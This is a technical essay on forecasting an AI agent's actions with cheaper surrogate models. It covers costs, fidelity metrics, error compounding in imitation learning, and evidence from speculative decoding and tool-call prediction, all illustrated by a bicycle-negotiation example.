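OpenAI charges less for requests that can wait. It halves the price for those it can process in batches and takes 30% off those it can finish at any time within two hours. These discounts suit large numbers of separate questions better than a long run, because an agent that sent its 40 steps one after another as two-hour requests could take more than three days.

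Measured times range from minutes to days. In OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, simulated running times on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer-use tasks, were about 40 minutes per task for GPT-6 Astra and about 75 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On AISI's network, the fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. That run and the two models' median runs cost around $10 an hour.

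A forecast is useful only if it arrives before the predictor has to act. If the buyer's agent starts a copy of the seller's agent when the original starts work, and both run at the same speed, the forecast arrives at about the same time as the real answer. To finish sooner, the copy needs a head start, a faster service, or delays that the simulation can skip. For example, the real seller's agent may wait an hour for its owner to approve a price, while the simulated owner can approve it at once.

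A company that tests its own agent before releasing it has days or weeks, so a 15-hour run may be acceptable. A buyer who must answer before someone else bids may have only a minute, in which the full copy could complete just four of the 40 steps. A less accurate surrogate that finished the run would be more useful to that buyer.

### What a surrogate saves

A surrogate mainly reduces the price of tokens, sometimes by a large factor. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI paid about $85 for a 100-million-token run on its simulated networks with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The Opus run cost 71 times as much as the DeepSeek run. AISI was comparing the models' hacking skill, so these figures don't show whether DeepSeek would do what Opus does.

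The saving shrinks if the surrogate takes more steps than the target. In the worked example, Sol's tokens cost a quarter as much as Astra's. If Sol needed 80 steps where Astra needed 40, its run would cost $14.64 without caching, compared with $16.48 for Astra, and $1.52 with caching, compared with $2.43. Models do differ in this way. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used, on average, over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. A surrogate that takes twice as many steps is probably also a poor imitation of the target.

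The predictor still has to simulate the environment. If tools and a rented computer cost $0.50 per run, the 40-step run costs $2.93 with Astra and $1.11 with Sol, so the surrogate is 2.6 times cheaper instead of four. The environment also includes other agents, such as those in Anthropic's office market. If all 69 used about the same number of tokens, replacing one with a free surrogate would reduce the cost of simulating the market by less than 2%.

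Building the environment can also take a long time. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into for $168. A surrogate for Astra would need the same network, or a simpler one in which it might behave differently. But AISI can reuse the network for other models, and has already tested three on it.

The predictor also has to spread the cost of building a surrogate over all its forecasts. Let B be that cost, c_full the cost of running the exact copy once, and c_sur the cost of running the surrogate once. The surrogate is cheaper overall if the number of forecasts is greater than

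B / (c_full − c_sur).

The cost of running the environment cancels out, because the predictor pays it either way.

Suppose a trading platform wants to train a student to imitate the 40-step agent. It runs the agent 2,000 times to get training data, at $2.43 per run, which costs $4,860, and spends another $1,000 on training. If the student costs 5 cents per run, the platform has to make about 2,460 forecasts before it saves any money. Even if training and running the student were free, it would need more than 2,000 forecasts to make up for the 2,000 runs it paid for. A platform that already had records of the agent's past work could avoid most of this cost.

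The calculation also depends on how long the target stays the same. If the seller's company switched to a new model after 1,000 forecasts, the platform would have spent $5,910 on the student, compared with $2,430 for the same number of forecasts from the exact copy.

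## How is a surrogate's accuracy measured?

A student that costs 5 cents to run instead of $2.43 saves money only if it does what the target would have done. Theory puts some limits on how well a small computation can predict a larger one. Within those limits, a predictor has to measure its surrogate's accuracy, and the result depends heavily on what the predictor counts as a match.

### Can a cheap computation predict an expensive one?

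In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. For example, some problems can be solved in a number of steps proportional to n² but not in a number proportional to n, where n is the length of the input. The proof starts by assuming that a fast program K can predict whether any other program will answer yes within a set number of steps. One can then write a program N that runs K on N's own code and gives the opposite answer, so K is wrong about N. This works only if K is fast enough for N to run it and still answer in time.

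The theorem therefore rules out a shortcut that works for every program, but a particular program may still have one. For example, anyone can predict the output of a program that counts to a billion and then prints "yes" without running it. A seller's agent could behave like N if it could run the buyer's surrogate and then do the opposite, but an agent whose job is to sell a bicycle has no obvious reason to. The theorem also concerns how running time grows as inputs get longer, so in its standard form it does not exclude a constant-factor saving, such as a surrogate that runs in a twentieth of its target's time. Versions for some other idealised computers do exclude certain savings of this kind, but only for some problems.

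*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) proves a more encouraging result about an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what a program will output. The algorithm treats each statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and sets prices so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this for all inputs. A trader who noticed the pattern could profit whenever the price was too low, so the algorithm must eventually learn to expect 0, 1 or 2 for the nth input by day n, even if running the program on that input would take far longer. If the outputs look random to every efficient method, the algorithm instead learns how often each one occurs, and would, for example, give a 10% chance that a distant digit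 of π is 7.

So a predictor can learn patterns in a computation without finishing it. But Garrabrant and colleagues call their own algorithm impractical, and they prove that no computable formula gives the time it will take to become confident of each provable statement. Their result also doesn't show how much of an AI agent's behaviour follows patterns that a surrogate could learn.

They distinguish uncertainty about an unfinished computation from uncertainty about an unobserved event, such as a coin toss. Forecasting an agent that samples its words involves both, and more computing cannot reveal the agent's next random draw.

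### Five scores for one forecast

Suppose the seller's agent has three possible replies to the $55 offer, and a surrogate gives them somewhat different probabilities.

| Reply | Target | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Accept $55 | 50% | 60% |
| Ask for $65 | 40% | 20% |
| Refuse to sell | 10% | 20% |

Suppose also that the buyer would pay $65, so the bicycle sells unless the agent refuses. The surrogate's accuracy could then be any of the following:

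| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the top choice | Both are most likely to accept | Yes |
| Total variation distance | (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 2 | 0.2 |
| KL divergence | 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) | 0.117 |
| Exact match of the action, one run each | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 | 40% |
| Agreement on the final decision, one run each | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 | 74% |

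Agreement on the top choice is easy to understand, and over many offers it gives a percentage. But it depends only on the most likely reply, so a surrogate that put the chance of acceptance at 99% would get the same score on this offer.

Total variation distance takes all the probabilities into account. It equals the surrogate's largest error in the probability of any reply or group of replies. Here it is 0.2 because the surrogate gives "ask for $65" a probability 20 percentage points too low. If the target's and surrogate's random draws were coordinated to make their replies match as often as possible, they would match 80% of the time, which is one minus the distance. One minus the distance is also the acceptance rate in speculative decoding, where a small model drafts text for a large one to check.

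KL divergence is the average, over the target's replies, of the logarithm of the ratio of the target's probability to the surrogate's. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and has no upper limit. It is infinite if the surrogate gives zero probability to a reply the target sometimes gives. For example, a surrogate with probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0% for refusing would have a total variation distance of only 0.1 but an infinite KL divergence, because the target sometimes refuses.

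The surrogate's 40% rate of exact matches is close to the 42% that one run of an exact copy would achieve. Always predicting "accept" would be right only 50% of the time.

All five scores are for a single context. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026), Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues define a strict form of imitation in which one agent stays within a fixed total variation distance of another for any mix of contexts. They note that nobody can test this properly, because there may be infinitely many contexts. In practice, a tester averages the score over a sample of contexts, and the surrogate may do worse in others. Adding total variation distances gives an upper limit on the error of a copy of a copy. If a student is within 0.05 of the target in every context, and a compressed copy of the student is within 0.03 of the student, the compressed copy is within 0.08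 of the target.

### What counts as the same action?

Most agents have far more than three possible actions because they call tools and fill in details such as names, dates and search terms. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran agents built on six models ten times each on 19 tasks, such as finding an email, looking up its sender and scheduling a meeting. The simulated tools always gave the same result for the same request, so any variation came from the models.

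To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one run's list of tools into the other's, divided that count by the length of the longer list, and subtracted the result from one. If one run looks up a contact, checks the calendar and creates an event, and another skips the calendar, the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. This score averaged 0.87. A second score, for the share of details that two runs had in common at each step, averaged 0.69. The final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

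The same runs can therefore look highly consistent or almost completely inconsistent. Because Yagubyan compared each agent with itself, these figures also suggest how well a surrogate could do when it makes its own random draws. If a surrogate's tool lists scored 0.85 against the target's, they would be about as close to the target's lists as those lists are to each other.

Agents completed the task correctly 90.2% of the time in the half of cases with more consistent tool lists, compared with 61.2% in the other half. Consistency in the details, however, had no significant relationship with success, perhaps because many of the differences were trivial, such as "Alice" and "alice". But the price in a negotiation is one of the details, so a score that ignored them would be useless to the buyer.

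A tester can also compare actions by meaning. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model trained to judge whether one statement implies or contradicts another. Two actions score 0 if each implies the other, 1 if they conflict, and 0.5 otherwise. "Deal" and "I'll take $55" would score 0. The scores are added up over two separate runs of an agent, with less weight given to later steps. This method avoids penalising differences in wording, but it pairs actions by step number, so if one run includes an extra step, every later action is paired with the wrong one.

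### Fidelity and correctness

Fidelity is how often a surrogate does what the target does, right or wrong. A surrogate that is better at the task than the target will fail to predict some of the target's mistakes. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran agents built on four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required combining facts from several passages. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the agent took at most two different sequences of actions across its ten runs but usually gave a wrong answer. A predictor that looked up the right answer would mispredict the agent's answer on most of these runs, while an exact copy would usually make the same mistake as the agent.

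Strict marking exaggerates this somewhat, because about 30% of these consistent errors on the hardest questions were correct answers in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

Two models may also agree because both are usually right. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives a hypothetical example of three independently trained models that are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time. The best model agrees with the worst at most 60% of the time and with the middle one at least 70% of the time. To check whether a student has learned to imitate its teacher, Stanton and colleagues train another student in the same way from a different teacher. If both students agree with the first teacher equally often, the agreement probably comes from general ability.

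A surrogate should also beat a baseline that always predicts the target's most common answer. If the seller's agent accepts 90% of offers, a baseline that always predicts "accept" is right 90% of the time. A surrogate that is right 92% of the time makes only a fifth fewer errors. That may still be a good result, because randomness in the agent's replies limits how accurate any predictor can be. If predicting the likelier reply to each offer would be right 94% of the time, the surrogate has achieved half of the possible improvement over the baseline: (92 − 90) / (94 − 90).

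### Step by step, or running alone

A tester scores a surrogate step by step by showing it the record of the target's run up to some point and asking for the next action. The next step again uses the target's real history, whatever the surrogate answered. By contrast, a surrogate that runs alone has to continue from its own actions, so its mistakes stay in its context. Karvonen and colleagues compared their two servers step by step.

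Step-by-step scoring requires only a log of the target's run. Letting the surrogate run alone also requires working tools, because the surrogate may make a request that the target never made, such as searching a different file. Step-by-step scoring is enough when a buyer's agent has all the messages so far and only has to predict the next one. A company that wants to predict the outcome of a 40-step run before it starts needs to let the surrogate run alone.

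A surrogate can do well on the first test and badly on the second. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied this problem in programs that learned to play video games by copying an expert. A program that learns to steer from a driver who always stays in the middle of the road gets no examples of recovering from the edge. Once it drifts there, it may make more mistakes than its score on the expert's driving would suggest.

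### How errors build up

Suppose the total variation distance between the target's and the surrogate's next-action distributions is at most ε whenever they have the same history. If they share random draws so that their actions match as often as possible, the chance that they first diverge at any given step is at most ε. Over T steps, the chance that they diverge at all is therefore at most Tε. The total variation distance between their trajectory distributions can't exceed this chance, so it is also at most Tε. For 40 steps with ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.4.

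If the distance between the agent and its surrogate is exactly ε at every step, they choose the same action at each step with probability at most 1 − ε. If both choose their actions as they go, the highest possible probability that they never diverge over T steps is therefore (1 − ε)^T.

| Agreement per step | No divergence in 10 steps | In 40 steps | In 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 13% | Almost 0% |
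| 99% | 90% | 67% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 61% |

To have a 90% chance of matching the target on all 500 steps, the surrogate would need to match it at each step about 99.98% of the time.

A surrogate's forecasts may still be good when its run diverges from the target's. Suppose the target chooses between two search terms 500 times, picking each with equal probability, and the surrogate picks the first term 51% of the time. The total variation distance per step is 0.01, so their runs will almost certainly diverge. But the distance between their whole trajectories is about 0.18, so the surrogate's probability for any outcome of the run would be wrong by at most about 18 percentage points. If the target always picked the first term and the surrogate picked it 99% of the time, the distance per step would still be 0.01, but the distance between trajectories would be over 0.99.

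Losses can grow faster than the length of the run if the surrogate never recovers from a mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of Ross and Bagnell's argument. A mistake at the first step, which has probability ε, spoils all T steps. A first mistake at the second step has probability ε(1 − ε) and spoils T − 1 steps, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is

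Tε + (T − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(T−1),

which is never more than T²ε. With ε = 0.01, a 40-step run has about 7 spoiled steps on average, compared with 0.4 if each mistake spoiled only one step. An 80-step run has about 25.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, confirm that losses can grow with the square of T in some problems. But losses grow only in proportion to T if the expert could soon recover from any mistake and the learner's error rate stays at ε in the situations its own actions lead to. Their training method, DAgger, aims for such an error rate. It runs the learner, asks the expert what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, adds the answers to the training data and repeats. A predictor that can query the target could train a surrogate in the same way.

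Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a learner can sometimes avoid loss that grows with the square of the run's length, even without querying the expert. They prove that its expected loss is at most the largest possible total payoff multiplied by the chance that it would act differently from the expert at least once in the run. If the only payoff is one sale at the end, a single mistake can lose at most that sale, however long the run.

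The chance that an imitator differs from the expert would normally rise with the number of steps. But Foster and colleagues prove that if the expert doesn't act randomly, this chance can depend on the number of complete demonstrations and not on their length. The imitator must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, and train with their standard loss function. In effect, longer demonstrations let it make fewer errors per step. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitators did not fall further behind the expert as the runs got longer.

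The main guarantee also assumes that some setting of the learner's parameters reproduces the expert exactly. A small surrogate of a much larger target may have no such setting. If the expert acts randomly and every step has its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the task's length.

### Different paths to the same decision

Two runs that diverge may still end in the same decision. A seller's agent may ask when the buyer can collect the bicycle and then accept $55, or accept first and ask afterwards. Each decision groups many trajectories, and grouping outcomes can never increase the total variation distance. In the three-reply example, the distance fell from 0.2 to 0.1 when accepting $55 and asking for $65 both counted as a sale.

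Mehta's experiment shows how large the difference between agreement on steps and agreement on answers can be. On 100 of the questions, pairs of runs by the agent built on Llama 3.1 70B agreed 38% of the time at the first step, 27% at the second and 13% at the third. Yet on average, 77% of its runs gave the most common answer to questions that required following a chain of facts, and 62% did on questions that compared two things. Overall, two runs must therefore have given the same answer at least half the time.

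Sometimes the path does decide the outcome, as in the two Django runs, only one of which repaired the software. Let s be the chance that the surrogate stays on the target's path throughout, and g the chance that they reach the same decision if it doesn't. They then agree on the decision with probability

s + (1 − s)g.

With 99% agreement per step over 500 steps, s is at most 0.7%, so the surrogate and the agent agree on about 90% of decisions if g is 90%, and about 50% if g is 50%. For a run this long, the step-by-step score is a very poor guide to how well the surrogate predicts the decision. A tester has to measure g directly, for example by running a compressed model and its original separately and comparing their decisions.

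That test also needs a baseline, because two unrelated agents that each complete 90% of their sales will agree on the outcome 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²).

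## What do draft models show about predicting large models?

Companies that serve large language models often speed them up with speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts what the large one will write. The technique tests these predictions token by token, so it has produced a large body of data on how often a small model matches a large one.

### How a draft model works

A language model normally runs once for each token it writes. When a server handles few requests, most of that time goes into moving the model's weights from memory to the processor, as Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues explain in *SPEED-Bench* (2026). Checking several tokens at once therefore takes little longer than writing one. In 2023, two teams, led by Yaniv Leviathan and Charlie Chen, published the standard way to exploit this.

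The large model is the target and the small one is the draft model. Each round has four steps:

1. The draft model writes k tokens, drawing each one from its own probabilities, q.
2. The target runs once on the text and all k tokens, which gives its own probabilities, p, at every position.
3. The server goes through the draft tokens in order and keeps each one with probability min(1, p/q).
4. At the first rejection, the server discards that token and all later ones. It draws a replacement from the leftover distribution, which is max(p − q, 0) for each token, divided by the sum over all tokens. If it rejects nothing, it draws one extra token from the target's probabilities.

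The three replies to the $55 offer illustrate this if we treat each reply as a single token and the surrogate as the draft model.

| Reply | Target (p) | Draft (q) | Chance of keeping it | Kept | Added by redrawing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept $55 | 50% | 60% | 5/6 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Ask for $65 | 40% | 20% | 1 | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Refuse to sell | 10% | 20% | 1/2 | 10% | 0% | 10% |

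The server keeps the draft's reply 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time, it replaces that reply with a request for $65, the only reply the draft produces less often than the target does. Each reply's total probability is then exactly the target's, so the draft changes only the speed of the output.

At temperature zero the rule is simpler. The server keeps a draft token only if it is the target's most likely token.

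### Why the acceptance rate measures overlap

The 80% in this example is one minus the total variation distance of 0.2. Kumar, Dao and May (2026), in *Speculative Speculative Decoding*, credit this result to Leviathan's team, and the proof is short. The draft proposes token x with probability q(x), and the server then keeps it with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). Both happen with probability min(p(x), q(x)), so the acceptance rate is

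α = Σ min(p(x), q(x)).

For any two numbers, |p − q| = p + q − 2 min(p, q). Summed over all tokens, p and q each come to 1, so

Σ |p(x) − q(x)| = 2 − 2α.

The total variation distance is half of the left-hand side, so it equals 1 − α.

The same algebra explains why redrawing restores the target's probabilities. The leftover amounts max(p − q, 0) also sum to 1 − α, how often the server redraws. Redrawing therefore adds max(p − q, 0) to the min(p, q) that each token already gets from accepted drafts, and the two sum to p.

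### From acceptance rates to tokens per round

A round always produces at least one token, because the server replaces the first one it rejects. It produces a second if the server keeps the first draft token, a third if it keeps the first two, and so on. If the server keeps each token with the same probability α, whatever happened to the others, the expected number of tokens per round is

1 + α + α² + … + α^k = (1 − α^(k+1)) / (1 − α).

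With α = 0.8 and k = 4, this is about 3.4 tokens, out of a possible 5.

In practice, the acceptance rate varies with the text. If it were 100% in half of the rounds and 60% in the other half, the average would still be 80%, but a round would produce about 3.65 tokens. The formula can still be accurate. Meng (2026), in *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*, measured an acceptance rate of 92.2% with five draft tokens per round. The formula predicts 4.94 tokens per round from that rate, and Meng counted 4.97.

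Many papers report only the number of tokens per round. The formula can convert this number into an approximate acceptance rate if the number of draft tokens is known.

### How often the target accepts a draft

Meng used two draft models with 1.5 billion weights each to predict a 7-billion-weight reasoning model on 500 mathematics problems. One draft and the target were distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, and the other draft was an ordinary Qwen model.

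Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?*, tested six kinds of drafter on ten sets of tasks. They divided the tasks into halves by entropy, which measures how evenly the target spreads its probability over possible next tokens. They report results on both halves, at two temperatures, for EAGLE-3, a small network attached to the target. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2025), in *Judge Decoding*, used GPT-4o, a strong model from another company, as the draft for Llama-405B. They had GPT-4o write complete answers and counted how many tokens Llama-405B accepted before its first rejection.

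| Draft and target | Tasks | Temperature | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled 1.5B for 7B (Meng) | Mathematics | 0.3 | 92.7% |
| Same pair | Mathematics | 0.9 | 91.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B for the same 7B (Meng) | Mathematics | 0.6 | About 80% |
| EAGLE-3 for Qwen3-4B (Zhou and colleagues) | Lower entropy | 0 | About 84% |
| Same pair | Lower entropy | 1 | About 80% |
| Same pair | Higher entropy | 0 | About 71% |
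| Same pair | Higher entropy | 1 | About 65% |
| GPT-4o for Llama-405B (Bachmann and colleagues) | Chat, mathematics and code | 0 | About 67% |

The figures marked "about" are conversions from lengths. The last is the roughest, since it comes from an average of roughly two accepted tokens.

The type of task makes a large difference, and broad labels such as "code" do not capture it. Of Zhou and colleagues' ten sets, LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, had the lowest entropy, and SWE-Bench, a set of software repairs like those that coding agents do, had the highest. But high entropy does not always mean low acceptance. In *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, Abdellatif (2026) used a 1.1-billion-weight draft for an older 7-billion-weight Llama model, and chat had both the highest entropy and the highest acceptance rate of the task types. Within each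 type, the correlation between entropy and acceptance was only −0.15 to −0.20.

When Meng raised the temperature from 0.3 to 0.9, the acceptance rate fell by only 1.2 percentage points, even though the share of draft tokens that were the target's most likely token fell from 91.7% to 83.6%. At a higher temperature both models spread their probability more widely, so the draft picks the target's most likely token less often, but the two distributions overlap almost as much as before.

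Larger draft models generally predict the large model better, but with diminishing returns. *Scaling Laws for Speculative Decoding* (2025) reports that acceptance rises with the logarithm of the draft's capacity, so each doubling of capacity adds about the same amount. *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (Zeng and Zanette, 2026) reports tests of a 70-billion-weight Llama model with drafts of 1 billion and 8 billion weights. The larger draft raised the average from 5.4 to 7.2 tokens per round on one set of tasks, but only from 4.1 to 4.4 on another. Both drafts proposed a tree of alternative continuations, which gave them several chances to match each token.

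Engineers choose a draft model's size for speed. According to *Speculative Decoding Scaling Laws (SDSL)* (2026), the fastest set-ups typically use drafts tens to hundreds of times smaller than the target. A predictor with enough compute to run a surrogate a fifth of the target's size might therefore do better than most published rates suggest.

Comparisons between types of drafter are less reliable, because research teams train their drafters on different data. On school mathematics problems, the published speedups of four drafters differed by up to 4.6 times the target's normal speed. When Zhou and colleagues retrained all four on the same data and ran them in the same software, the largest difference fell to 1.5 times the normal speed.

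### When a match is guaranteed

Sharma (2026), in *When Is a Draft Accepted?*, works out how different two models must be before they can disagree at temperature zero. Let a be the target's probability for its most likely token and b its probability for the second most likely. The draft is certain to choose the same token if its KL divergence from the target is less than

a ln(2a/(a + b)) + b ln(2b/(a + b)).

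This limit is the size of the smallest error that can change the draft's choice. That error gives the top two tokens equal probability and leaves the others unchanged. If the target's probabilities are 50% and 40%, as they are for accepting $55 and asking for $65, the limit is 0.006. If they are 99% and 1%, it is 0.64, more than a hundred times higher. The limit cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

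A draft model beyond the limit may still predict the target's reply correctly. The surrogate for the seller's agent has a KL divergence of 0.117, about 20 times the limit, but its most likely reply is still the same as the target's. Another surrogate with the same divergence could have a different most likely reply, so a low average divergence doesn't guarantee a match at points where the target's top replies are almost equally likely.

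Sharma also measured how often such points occur by having the model Qwen3-4B write 128 tokens in reply to each of 500 chat prompts. At the median token, the model gave its first choice a probability of 98.8%, and the limit was 0.62. At the least certain 5% of tokens, the first choice had a probability of 39% or less. The lowest 5% of limits were 0.007 or less.

### Why these rates flatter a surrogate

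Acceptance rates measure how well a draft model predicts one token at a time, because the server corrects each rejected token before the draft model guesses again. Suppose the seller's agent writes a 300-token reply and a draft model has a 92% chance of matching each token. If the server tested the draft at every token, it would make about 24 corrections. Without corrections, a surrogate would match only 11 or 12 tokens on average before its first mismatch, even if its random draws were coordinated with the agent's as well as possible.

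The same limitation applies to Meng's main finding, that acceptance did not fall as answers grew longer. Excluding answers that reached the length limit, acceptance held steady or rose slightly over the first 8,000 tokens at temperature zero and the first 12,000 at 0.6. A longer text evidently did not make the next token harder to predict, but the draft model always had the target's version of that text to predict from.

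These corrections also require the target to run on every token. Speculative decoding saves time, but the target does at least as much arithmetic as it would alone, so the method by itself does not let the buyer's agent make a forecast with less computation.

An average over tokens also gives little weight to decisions. Most tokens finish a word, close a bracket or copy a number, and a small model can often predict them. In Meng's tests, the target accepted at least 93% of numbers and mathematical operators from either draft. For words that can change the direction of reasoning, such as "wait", "however" and "check", it accepted 79% from the DeepSeek draft and 44% from the Qwen draft. In a related count, a fixed list of such words made up less than 1% of tokens, so even a large error on them would hardly change the average. If 299 tokens of the seller's reply matched 95% of the time and the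 one that settled the price matched 50% of the time, the average would still be 94.8%.

Many drafters also learn from the target's own output. *AngelSpec* (2026) reports results for a drafter that proposes three tokens at a time, before and after training on text written by the target. At temperature zero, the share of first tokens that the target accepted rose only from 79.9% to 81.4%, but the share of rounds in which it accepted all three nearly doubled, from 26.6% to 52.4%. Some researchers train drafts to maximise acceptance itself, as Xia, Li and colleagues do in *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026). Sharma used a method of this kind in *TVP* (2026) and increased the number of accepted tokens by 9.8% over a standard training objective.

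How much a surrogate needs this training is less clear. *Flatter Tokens Are More Valuable for Speculative Draft Model Training* (Fan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes ready-made drafts as poorly aligned with their targets. Yet Meng's DeepSeek draft reached 92% without training on the target's output, and further training on about 10,000 worked solutions did not help. One likely reason is that both models had already learned from the same teacher. The Qwen draft had not learned from that teacher, but it was still related to the target, which DeepSeek had built from a Qwen model.

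Training on the target can also stop helping in longer runs. Meng cites earlier experiments in which trained drafters became steadily less accurate as the output grew, and gave almost no speedup after about 20,000 tokens. The researchers attributed this to training on much shorter texts. A platform that trained a surrogate on short negotiations could have the same problem with long ones.

Finally, many drafters are not independent models. In *Trees from Marginals*, Oda, Mathieu and colleagues (2026) distinguish standalone drafters, which share only a vocabulary with the target, from adapters, which reuse its weights or internal states. Internal states are the numbers the target computes on the way to its probabilities, and they can contain information about several tokens ahead. All six of Zhou and colleagues' drafters, including EAGLE-3, use these internal states. The buyer's agent has no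 access to those of the seller's agent. The seller's company has access, but it would have to run the target to produce them. In the table, only the rates from Meng and from Bachmann and colleagues come from separate models. Of these, only Meng's Qwen draft was both small and without a shared teacher.

### Agreement without shared random draws

In speculative decoding, the server compares p with q before it decides whether to keep a token. This coordinates the two models' random choices so that they agree as often as possible. A surrogate that makes its own random draws lacks this coordination. In the bicycle example, independent draws lower the rate of agreement from 80% to 40% for the draft model and from 100% to 42% for an exact copy.

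Some systems do test drafts against independent draws. In *ReAnchor* (2026), the target draws its own token at each position, and the server keeps the draft's token only if the two match. Oda and colleagues point out that under a rule like this, a model can reject drafts from an identical copy of itself. Acceptance rates from such systems are closer to the chance that one run of a surrogate predicts one run of the target, but they are not directly comparable with rates from the standard rule.

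The relevant rate depends on the forecast. Overlap is the right measure if the buyer's agent is estimating the probability that the seller will accept, because it limits the error in that estimate. If the agent instead runs the surrogate once and uses the result as its prediction, the relevant figure is 40%.

Sharing random numbers recovers much of the difference. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) analyses two samplers that use the same random numbers without access to each other's probabilities. They agree with probability at least (1 − d)/(1 + d), where d is the total variation distance between their distributions. When d = 0.2, this bound is about 67%. With the sampling method that Karvonen and colleagues describe, the target and the surrogate in the bicycle example would agree about 77% of the time, close to the maximum of 80%.

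Zeng and Zanette use this idea to improve drafts without retraining the draft model. Their method generates the random numbers before drafting starts, so the server can prioritise tokens that those numbers make more likely to be chosen. On one set of tasks, the average rose from 3.8 to 4.7 tokens per round, with EAGLE-3 drafting for an 8-billion-weight Llama model at temperature 1.

They also tested a harder kind of prediction, which Kumar and colleagues had introduced. While the target checks one draft, the draft model prepares the next for several possible results of the check. Each result includes how many tokens the server will keep and which token it will draw next. With a 1-billion-weight draft model and a 70-billion-weight Llama target, the draft model had prepared for the actual result 59.8% of the time. Using the random numbers raised this to 77.9%. The buyer's agent would need the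 seller's seed for a similar gain.

### Different words for the same answer

Acceptance rates can also make a surrogate look worse than it is, because the target may reject a token that changes only the wording. In an experiment by Bachmann and colleagues, Llama-405B rejected many tokens in GPT-4o's answers, which were generally good but worded differently from its own, and in human-written Wikipedia summaries. The researchers then trained a small add-on to judge whether each draft token was correct, even if the target would have written something else. With an 8-billion-weight Llama model as the draft, this made Llama-405B nine times faster than normal and kept its scores on a range of tests.

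That experiment was about the quality of answers, but a predictor has to match what the target would say. An add-on that approves any good answer would approve both a polite offer of $65 and an equally polite acceptance of $55, even if the target would give only one of them. A better test is whether the draft's text means the same as the target's.

*Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes such a test on 20,496 pairs of reasoning steps, in which the draft wrote without corrections from the target. The two steps had the same meaning in 45.8% of pairs, but only about 20% of all pairs matched in meaning and contained no token that ordinary speculative decoding would have rejected. Counting exact words therefore missed more than half of the agreement in meaning. The meaning differed in the other 54% of pairs, so wording explains only part of the mismatch. Some of those pairs may still have led to the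 same final answer.

*Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (Valluri, Nguyen and Grover, 2026) uses a model as its own draft. Partway through the model's reasoning, a second copy stops reasoning and starts writing the answer, while the first continues. The two answers may differ early on in a detail such as a variable's name and then agree for long stretches, so the system also looks for matching text after the first rejected part of the draft. The method cut total waiting time by up to 24.1%, but the drafts were useful only if the copy had already done a substantial part of the reasoning. A predictor that cut an exact copy's reasoning short to save money could therefore get a different answer.

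Experiments with looser acceptance rules suggest that many rejected draft tokens would have changed more than the wording of an answer. *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026) compares five rules that accept some draft tokens the standard rule would reject. The rules that saved the most rounds also reduced accuracy the most, and one made a Qwen model's answers 1.4 times as long.

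## How well do small models predict an agent's next action?

Speculative decoding tests a small model one token at a time, but most tokens don't affect which action an agent takes. Several systems save time by having a fast model guess which tool a slower agent will call next, and with what request. How often these guesses are correct is the most direct evidence of how well a fast model predicts an agent's choices.

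### Starting work before the agent asks for it

An agent normally reasons for several seconds, calls a tool and waits for the result. Suppose the seller's agent is about to search for the prices of similar bicycles. While it is still reasoning, a fast model guesses the search and the system runs it in the background. If the agent then requests the same search, the result is ready or on its way. Otherwise, the system discards the result and runs the agent's own call, so a wrong guess doesn't change what the agent does.

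A guess usually counts as a hit only if the tool and all of its arguments match, because the details of order 1042 are no use to an agent that asked about order 1024. The guessed call must also be safe to make early. *Speculate with Memory* (Li, Ye et al., 2026) allows only calls that read information, such as searches and page loads, and not calls that change something, such as cancelling an order.

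Li and colleagues estimate that guessing an agent's next action with a fast model is worthwhile above about 5% accuracy, because the fast model costs between a tenth and a hundredth as much as the agent and a wrong guess wastes little else. Accuracy that is good enough for an engineer could still be far too low for a buyer, who may lose the sale by acting on a wrong forecast.

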